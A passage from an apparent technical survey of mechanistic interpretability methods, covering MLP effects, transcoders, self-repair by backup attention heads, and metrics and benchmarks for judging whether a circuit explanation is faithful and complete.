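Next, measure how much of the head's effect passes through MLPs. Replace the head's output with its output from the second prompt and hold the later heads at their original outputs. Do this once with the later MLPs held at their original outputs too, and once with the MLPs free to respond. If $m$ is the original logit difference, then

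$$\text{direct effect} = m - m_{\text{held}}, \qquad \text{effect through MLPs} = m_{\text{held}} - m_{\text{free}}$$

Suppose that $m$ is 3.0 and falls to 2.8 with the MLPs held and to 0.9 with the MLPs free. The head then contributes only 0.2 of the answer's lead directly and another 1.9 through the MLPs. Measuring routes through later heads requires a separate run.

This procedure can miss an MLP that acted before the head, because the head's direct contribution may look like a complete explanation. Passing the vector at the attended position after each layer through the head's OV circuit can reveal such a step. If the result favours "Apple" only after the middle layers have written to the "Music" position, the head is reading out information that those layers added. Patching the MLPs at that position shows whether the information came from them or from earlier attention.

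The last step is to find out what the MLP computes. A large effect through an MLP could mean that it only strengthened an answer that was already there. To check, one can vary the inputs over a grid, such as all pairs of numbers up to 100, and see which rule predicts the MLP's output. The inputs should include cases where copying, strengthening and computing would give different answers.

### When an MLP can be treated as passive

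An explanation can leave out an MLP that makes no difference to the claim being tested. If the claim is about a head's effect on one answer over another, this means $m_{\text{held}}$ and $m_{\text{free}}$ are nearly equal, and replacing the MLP's output with its output from the second prompt barely changes the logit difference.

The name movers in GPT-2 small come close to this, because they copy names straight to the output and no later MLP has to convert what they write. But Wang and colleagues tested the copying on vectors taken after the first MLP, which acts almost as a second embedding. Stolfo and colleagues also found large effects from the first MLP at the operands, as did Nikankin and colleagues. In these cases, it is reasonable to treat the first MLP as part of how the model represents a token, but the calculation should still include it.

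An MLP can be passive for one question and active for another. For example, an MLP that raises the logits of all club names equally doesn't affect the model's choice between Real Madrid and Juventus, but it helps explain why the model names a club rather than a city. As with heads, MLPs that supply the same information can each look passive when tested alone, so the test should include the whole group.

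### Transcoders

Examining an MLP neuron by neuron is slow, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) instead trains a substitute, called a transcoder, to imitate what the MLP does to its input. In the form given by *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), with $h$ for the input, its output is

$$\mathrm{TC}(h) = \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(u_k\cdot h + b_k)\, d_k + c$$

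Each feature $k$ takes the dot product of the input with a direction $u_k$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the feature is active only if the dot product exceeds a threshold set by $b_k$. An active feature adds a multiple of $d_k$ to the output. Training rewards matching the MLP's output closely while keeping few features active at a time.

This makes it easy to compute how one feature influences another. An earlier feature with activation $f$ and output direction $d$ adds $f\,(d\cdot u_k)$ to the input of feature $k$, whatever else the vector contains, whereas its effect in the original MLP depends on the rest of the vector.

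Barez and colleagues explain that the replacement model behind an attribution graph also includes corrections for the errors in each layer, so it can match the original model's activations on that prompt exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the features describe the real computation. If the corrections are large, much of the computation may lie outside the graph.

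### Right output, wrong mechanism

A transcoder can match an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the network's method, with two features for each number, one for positive values and one for negative values.

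Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder added a feature that activated on this list and produced the whole output. Training favours this because it takes one active feature instead of three. The original network, however, handles each number independently, so a graph built from this transcoder would wrongly show that the first output depends on the second and third inputs.

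One can detect this by comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the network's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. In this example, training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian removed the memorised feature. Olah presented these results as preliminary and expects that transcoders should not match the Jacobians of real models perfectly, because the neurons in real models share features in ways that blur the Jacobian.

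### Good reconstruction is not good replacement

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested substitutes for MLPs in real models by measuring two kinds of error. Reconstruction error is the share of variance in the MLP's output that the substitute fails to reproduce. Replacement error is how much the model's next-token predictions change when the substitute takes the MLP's place.

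They compared transcoders with a simple alternative, which keeps only the MLP's most active neurons at each token and passes their combined output through one trained linear map. In Gemma 3 4B, this alternative had a much higher reconstruction error than the transcoders but a lower replacement error, and they found the same in other models. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without affecting what the model predicts. Without the linear map, keeping only the most active neurons did badly on both measures.

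Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations. The match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is perfect, and the copies accounted for nearly all of it. The other features reached about 0.05.

Those other features also depended heavily on the transcoder's random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders, each with a million features, from different starting values, and only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder. Nearly half of these were copies of neurons.

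For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, the transcoder features with strong effects were copies of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. Removing their contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A researcher could therefore have found the right MLP step here either with a transcoder or by studying the neurons directly.

Transcoders still represent some things that neurons do not. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the right phrase in 76% of cases, while single neurons almost never were. But the model may not use a feature just because people can label it. Before relying on a feature, it makes sense to check that it reappears in a second training run and that removing the matching neurons or direction from the original MLP has the predicted effect.

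Errors can also build up when substitutes replace many layers at once. *DifFRACT* (2026) warns of this for an image generator, but the images changed little when transcoders replaced all 32 MLPs. Measuring each layer's fit separately could not have shown that the images would hold up.

### Skipped steps in cross-layer transcoders

A cross-layer transcoder lets a feature in one layer write directly to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This keeps graphs small when several layers build up the same feature. But *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that the transcoder can also turn a multi-step computation into one-step shortcuts.

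The demonstration uses a small network whose method is known. Its first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer checks whether both are true. The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly with no active features in the second. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of all four inputs and wrote the final answer directly. But the real network no longer produces the right answer when its second-layer neuron is removed.

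Training favours such shortcuts because giving a feature extra output layers adds little to the training penalty. In one common version of the penalty, it grows with the length of the vector formed by joining a feature's output vectors end to end. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers then adds only twice as much penalty as a feature that writes to one, whereas four separate features would add four times as much.

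Evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, cross-layer transcoders had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. For a software licence that Gemma 2 2B had memorised, the ordinary transcoders' graph showed general features for present-tense verbs working together with memorised text, while the cross-layer graph showed mostly direct links from the earliest layers. Nobody knows the true circuit for that text, so the comparison doesn't show which graph is right.

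These shortcuts are a particular problem when looking for what an attention explanation left out, because the graph may omit the same MLP step. If a graph shows no important features in some layer, you can check it by patching that layer's MLP in the original model. If the answer changes, the graph has skipped a step.

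## Backup heads and self-repair

Ablating a head may barely change the logit difference even when the head contributed much of the answer, because later components can compensate for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. The compensating components can also look unimportant, because they contribute little while the original head is intact.

### From backup name movers to the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching on the damaged model and called the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect "backup name movers". In the undamaged model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mostly copy "John". Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups were caused by dropout, which randomly switches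 off parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute in GPT-2. They used 1,209 factual prompts and ablated one layer at a time, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the ablation hurt the model's output less than losing the layer's direct contribution alone would. Without self-repair, one would expect it to hurt at least as much, since it may also disrupt later layers.

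The Hydra effect is named after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace lost ones. On one prompt, for example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more, while other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two effects together made up for about 70% of the loss.

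### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some repair on average. But the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the correct logit even rose after the ablation.

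Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, because removing a head also changes $\sigma$, the number by which it divides. If $\sigma'$ is the value after the ablation and all other outputs stay the same, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so $\sigma'$ is smaller than $\sigma$ and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. For a logit difference of 3, the 0.30 term would be only 0.06, which is another reason to measure logit differences.

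As a rough guide, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where that contribution is largest. Setting the head's output to zero makes this effect stronger. For one head in Pythia-160M, replacing its output with outputs from other text reduced $\sigma$ on 91% of such tokens, while replacing it with zeros reduced $\sigma$ on all of them.

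A second source of self-repair is reduced erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the MLP no longer subtracts the 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a small number of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt. Copy-suppression heads such as 10.7 contribute to self-repair in the same way.

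Another head may also take over the task. The signals a name mover uses to select what to copy remain in the residual stream after that head is removed, and a later head can use them. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and that these heads start copying when given the residual vectors that the name movers normally receive. Rushing and Nanda doubt that this happens for every kind of head. They saw no apparent backups for induction heads or previous-token heads, but describe this evidence as anecdotal.

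A more recent finding may explain some of the repair in newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to write a vector that partly cancels what the previous layer wrote. When they scaled one layer's output up or down, the cancellation in the next layer changed nearly in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer's output pointed partly in the direction of the missing vector, most strongly in early layers. They caution that this last effect may have a separate cause. The cancellation cannot explain the backup name movers in GPT-2, because GPT-2 does not show it.

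In models that do show it, cancellation also affects direct contributions. A head can get credit for something that the next layer immediately removed.

### Conditional co-ablation

If a backup does little until other heads are gone, one way to find it is to remove those heads first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this idea into a score. They start with a set $S$ of primary heads, such as the name movers, and test every other head $u$ twice, once with $S$ in place and once with $S$ ablated:

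$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_M$ is the model's logits after ablating the heads in $M$, so $z_\varnothing$ is the normal output. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by taking its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its normal probability, and averaging over prompts. The score is therefore how much a head's ablation effect grows once the primary heads are ablated. A head whose effect grows from 0.01 to 0.09 scores 0.08. A head whose effect is 0.50 in both cases scores zero, as does one that never has any effect.

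Gong and colleagues also prove that some common measurements on the intact model can miss a backup completely. They construct a network in which the correct answer gets a fixed boost from the primary heads or, if those are missing, from head $b$. Another head, $n$, is just as active, but nothing uses its output. While the primary heads work, removing either $b$ or $n$ or slightly changing its output has no effect. The two heads have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects, so any score based on these must rate them equally. Once the primary heads are gone, $b$ supplies the whole boost and $n$ still does nothing.

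The proof covers only those three measurements, taken one head at a time. Attention patterns, which it does not cover, do help to find the backups in GPT-2 small. From the last position, the eight backups attend to the correct name with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6 gives that name a weight of 0.29 but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference while the name movers are in place. Someone who saw only its pattern would take it for a name mover and greatly overestimate that contribution. The pattern does indicate what the head can do, since its contribution rises to 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

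### Results in GPT-2 small

On Gong and colleagues' prompts, the logit difference was 2.57 without ablation. Ablating the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, and ablating the eight backups alone lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects (0.67). About half of the original logit difference remained, so these heads cannot be the only source of the answer.

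The direct contributions show where the repair came from:

| | Normal run | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The backups gained 1.11 and the other heads gained 1.16, so about half of the repair by attention heads came from outside the documented backups. Much of that half is probably reduced suppression, because the other heads include the two negative name movers, which have less to suppress when the name movers are gone.

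Conditional co-ablation ranked the documented backup heads above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941. The best attribution method on the intact model reached 0.665, and measuring ablation effects only after removing the name movers reached 0.758. Comparing the effects before and after the removal therefore matters more than the removal alone. But only four of the eight documented backups were among the method's eight highest-ranked heads.

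A high score is partly to be expected, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues built a second list of five dormant heads without any such removal, using attention to the correct name, copying and a low direct contribution. The score found these with an AUROC of 0.983. (Three of the five were documented backups.)

The ranking also depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output. Removing each of the 16 closest sets gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either. When they froze its scale, the AUROC rose to 0.983 and the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth.

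To test whether the top eight heads carried out the repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and froze those eight at their normal outputs, so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the documented backups were frozen and 0.27 when random heads were. Freezing eight heads selected by a weaker method lowered it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Freezing a negative name mover also prevents repair, because the head keeps suppressing the name at full strength. A large fall therefore shows that the heads' response matters, but not that they are backups.

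A circuit's incompleteness here is the gap between how it and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked the backups lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding instead the eight heads with the largest effects after the name movers were removed lowered it to 0.18, although only one of those heads was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the full model's response without containing the right heads.

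### Other models and another task

Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from six families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, on repeating a random sequence of tokens. In each model, they ablated the four strongest induction heads together with ten more heads. Across the models, the ten heads they selected using their score caused 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ten random heads.

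This is weaker evidence than the result in GPT-2 small. In three of the eight models, ordinary single-head ablation on the intact model selected more damaging heads than conditional co-ablation did. Averaged over families, the best intact-model method was also slightly better than conditional co-ablation (6.9 times the random damage, versus 6.7). The test measures only joint damage, so it doesn't show that the selected heads were dormant before.

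Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and did not find one. They studied how four models select a person or a thing to complete sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". In each model they found a circuit of connections that restored at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. They then removed that circuit and searched the remaining connections for another, but the best one restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they removed only the 20 most important connections, the best circuit among the rest restored at most 6%.

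The two studies removed different things. Gong and colleagues removed heads near the end of the computation and left intact every signal that those heads normally use. In the animacy circuits, one of the most important connections ran from the input to the first MLP. If removing it also deprives later components of information about the verb, those components could not replace one another even if they were redundant. The animacy result is therefore good evidence against a second, separate route from the input to the answer, but not against backups for a single step. Punzo and colleagues also note that their search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

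### Whether a backup belongs in the explanation

Wang and colleagues argue that an explanation must include the backup heads. They imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. Either circuit alone can reproduce the model's answers, but an explanation that names only one wrongly implies that the model would fail without it. Gong and colleagues likewise hold that an explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how other parts take over when one fails. This matters for removing a behaviour, because disabling only the name movers would leave most of it in place.

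One objection is that an explanation of an output should describe the run that produced it. Both circuits run in the imagined model, but a fully dormant backup head writes nothing that affects the answer, so it is not part of how the model reached "Mary". On this view, the name movers caused the answer even though the model would have given it without them.

Ablation is poorly suited to showing causes when several are each enough to produce the effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, on which an effect depends on a cause if it would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis, who formalised the theory, held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. Mueller warns that interpretability methods often overlook this and so miss causes. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether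 the original layer or the one that compensates is responsible, and suggest using theories of actual causality, which deal with the causes of particular events, to decide.

How much backup heads count in an explanation depends on what "because" means, as in the 2019 debate over attention weights. An account of how the model produced this output should credit a backup head only with what it contributed in the normal run. In GPT-2 small, the eight backup heads together contributed 0.57 in that run. A claim that the model would have answered differently without a certain head has to include everything the backups would contribute once that head was removed.

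### How to detect self-repair

1. Compare each head's direct contribution with the fall in the logit difference when you ablate it. If the contribution is much larger than the fall, something probably made up for the loss. Check single prompts as well as the average, because repair on some prompts can cancel damage on others.
2. List the direct contributions of all later heads and MLPs before and after the ablation. A contribution that grows from near zero suggests a backup, and a negative one that moves towards zero suggests reduced erasure. If none of them changes but the logit still recovers, the cause is the normalisation.
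3. Repeat the ablation with outputs from other prompts instead of zeros, and with the normalisation scale frozen. Repair that disappears was a side effect of the intervention.
4. Choose a set of primary heads by their direct contributions, since self-repair can hide them from ablation. Ablate the set and compute the conditional co-ablation score for every other head. In GPT-2 small, one correct name mover was enough for an AUROC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set lowered it to 0.74.
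5. Ablate the primary heads and the highest-scoring candidates together. Damage well above the sum of the separate effects is a sign of redundancy. Compare it with the damage from random sets of the same size.
6. With the primary heads ablated, freeze the candidates at their normal outputs. If the answer gets worse, their response was part of the repair, and the sign of their direct contributions shows whether they were supplying the answer or had stopped suppressing it.

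## Measuring whether a circuit is complete

An explanation that starts from one head's attention must also include the components that feed the head, those that use its output, and those that would take over if it were removed. Together they form a circuit. To test whether a circuit contains enough, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the model still shows the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging the result, and most later measures are variations on them.

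### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit and $F$ the average logit difference over a set of prompts. $F(C)$ is this average when everything outside $C$ is ablated, and $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the members of a set $K$.

- Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small.
- Completeness requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of $C$. This number is the incompleteness for $K$.
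- Minimality requires that for every member $v$ there is some $K$, not containing $v$, for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Suppose head A supplies a logit difference of 2, and head B supplies the same amount but only when A is removed. The full model and the circuit {A} both score 2, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. Removing $K$ = {A} from both leaves the circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the full model still scores 2 because B now supplies the logit difference. The incompleteness is therefore 2, which equals the full model's original score.

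The circuit {B} has the same scores. Ablating everything outside it removes A, and removing A activates B. A circuit can therefore be perfectly faithful even though its only member writes nothing in a normal run, so circuit faithfulness does not guarantee a faithful explanation in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

The circuit {A, B} is faithful and complete. It is also minimal, but only because the definition lets us choose $K$, the set of heads to remove first. Removing B changes nothing while A is present, but if we first remove $K$ = {A}, removing B lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0. A third head that never affects the answer would fail the minimality test, because removing it changes nothing for any choice of $K$.

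In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed cases where these definitions give odd results. In one, node A does the whole task, and two other nodes output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit with all three nodes meets all three criteria, because removing only one of the pair ruins the output. Node A alone meets them too, so the criteria don't single out one circuit. If we treat the pair as a single node, the larger circuit is no longer minimal, so the result also depends on how finely we divide the model. Since $K$ may be empty, an unfaithful circuit always counts as incomplete. For example, the circuit made of A and the −1 node is incomplete, but removing the −1 node makes it complete.

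### Scores of the indirect-object circuit

On their own, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified give a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads (such as all the name movers), and ten sets from a greedy search that added one node at a time to make the incompleteness as large as possible. The random sets and the classes all gave small values. The greedy search found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for the right name. The definition covers every subset, so the circuit is not complete. The greedy sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has a clear interpretation of them. (Conditional co-ablation is a more direct way to look for missing heads, but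 only for one chosen $K$.)

For minimality, Wang and colleagues found a set $K$ for every member of the circuit such that removing the member changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04, so some heads have barely enough effect to justify including them.

They also scored a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit. But removing whole classes of heads, or even random sets of heads, quickly showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Ranking the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the worse one. The greedy search, however, found similarly large failures in both.

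The 87% also depends heavily on components outside the circuit, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the MLPs in place. When they ablated every MLP after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The score shows that few other heads are needed when the MLPs are intact, but it doesn't show which steps the MLPs perform.

### How far the test moves the score

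Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections (edges) or complete paths
- what to put in place of an activation
- whether to treat each token position separately
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it in an altered one
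- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

A comparison of seven published studies found that no two had made the same six choices. The last two choices interact. Restoring a circuit's normal activations in an altered run lets information flow through connections outside the circuit, whereas ablating everything else in a normal run does not.

They then retested the indirect-object circuit, expressing the score as the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers:

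| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from single three-name prompts instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every position instead of only the specified ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts where the right name comes second | Higher than where it comes first |
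| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues described connections between heads at particular positions, so the test that best fits their claim ablates edges and treats each position separately. The median score under that test was well above 100%. A circuit that scores this high is probably missing connections that lower the logit difference in the full model.

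The order of averaging and dividing matters because some prompts have small logit differences. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

Scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, even under the original procedure. The middle half of the scores spanned up to about 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. This is a serious problem for explaining a single output, because a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on that output's prompt.

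The replacement value can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Replacing its signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros destroys the position information. So the connection belongs to the circuit if we ablate with zeros, but not if we ablate with activations from other prompts. Three search algorithms had earlier appeared to miss parts of the true circuit in such models, but researchers had defined that circuit using zeros, while the algorithms used activations from other prompts. When both used the same kind of replacement, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

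The same applies to the sentence about Mary and John. If the outputs of components outside the circuit are replaced with zeros, the circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Replacing them with their averages over prompts with three names preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name the model produces.

### What scores of 3.48 and 0.07 mean

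Many studies now subtract what is left when everything is ablated. With $m$ for the logit difference and $\varnothing$ for the empty circuit,

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) reports scores far above and far below 1 for circuits made of sparse autoencoder features instead of heads. The inputs were beginnings of sentences with two possible readings. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" starts a new clause. A circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70m scored 3.48 on this type of sentence, and a circuit of 179 features in Gemma-2-2b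 scored 0.07 on another type ("The guitarist knew the song").

The score of 3.48 means that, relative to the empty circuit, the circuit's preference was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. Hanna and Mueller infer that the circuit lacks many features that favour the opposite reading. Averaging a ratio over only 24 sentences of each type may also have inflated the score. The score of 0.07 means that the circuit produced almost none of the preference, so most of the necessary features were missing. Getting close to 1 required many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

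The labelled features still matter despite both scores. When Hanna and Mueller set Pythia's subject and object features by hand, the model's preference between the readings reversed, while changing random features had no effect. An incomplete circuit can therefore support the claim that a feature matters, but it can't show that nothing else does.

### Causal scrubbing and statistical tests

The tests so far check which components are in a circuit, but not claims about what those components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks both. The explanation has to state which facts about the prompt each component depends on. The experimenter then replaces the component's activation with its activation on another random prompt that shares those facts. If the explanation is right, the output should hardly change. For example, if the S-inhibition heads pass on only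 which name is repeated and whether it first came before or after "and", we should be able to take their outputs from any prompt that shares those two facts.

The full test makes replacements separately along every path through the network. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model.

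A vague explanation that lets every component depend on the whole prompt gets a perfect score because it permits no replacements. Similarly, the full model is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for itself. A good score is therefore informative only if the explanation rules out many possible dependencies.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues turned criteria similar to those of Wang and colleagues into statistical tests that don't require a search over subsets. In general, such a test compares a circuit with what chance would produce. If only ten of 1,000 random circuits of the same size come as close to the full model, luck is unlikely to explain the match (p ≈ 0.01). But a circuit can beat random circuits and still recover only a small part of the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues, citing Shi and colleagues among others, say that many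 published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes many of these choices so that researchers can compare methods for finding circuits. It covers indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions (ARC), in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with a fixed altered version that supplies the replacement activations. The final scores use a private test set, which for indirect object identification contains names and objects that are not in the public data.

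The benchmark scores a method by the circuits it finds at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised faithfulness of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is high when circuits strongly favour the right answer. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 when circuits of every size behave like the full model. CMD is the relevant score for explaining an output, because the explanation should include components that made the answer less likely.

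Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published standings in November 2025. The main baseline, edge attribution patching, estimates every edge's effect from gradients and keeps the largest. A variant averages the gradients over several intermediate activations. One of the strongest entries, by Nikankin and others, also discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the training data. Their CMD scores included:

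| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Same, with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Entry by Nikankin and others | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not entered |

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes another entry, a hybrid of four methods, and reports that it had the best overall CMD and CPR on the leaderboard. Its CMD averages 0.03 across the three settings for which Arad and colleagues list it, the same as the baseline with averaged gradients. Methods have little room to improve on the easy tasks, but their scores still differ on the harder ones. The leaderboard stayed open, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) used the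 benchmark to test another attribution method on Llama 3.1.

A CMD of 0.03 is less impressive than it sounds, because the score depends little on the small circuits that people can read. The ten sizes are unevenly spaced, and nine tenths of the area comes from circuits with more than 10% of the edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2% of the edges and everything from 5% upwards would score about 0.035. A method would score 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing even with half of the edges.

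A low CMD also doesn't guarantee that a method found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect object identification. On that model, the gradient-based methods distinguished true edges from others with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores.

CPR rewards circuits for favouring the right answer, even when they favour it more strongly than the model does. The hybrid entry scored 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2, so its circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the model does. If faithfulness averages 2.43, its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, must be at least 1.43. The same entry has a CMD of 0.03 on this task, so the two scores must come from different circuits.

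*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying strong negative components, because including these components in small circuits lowers faithfulness and raises CMD. This is a fair objection to using CMD to compare methods. But a circuit that contains the suppressing heads without the heads they suppress does behave differently from the model, and someone using it as an explanation would want the score to show that.

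### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often speak of "the" circuit for a task, and in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether there is only one. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C" again, and has to produce "D". They kept the task the same and varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran three searches for each combination of five Pythia models and five token sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which produced 75 circuits.

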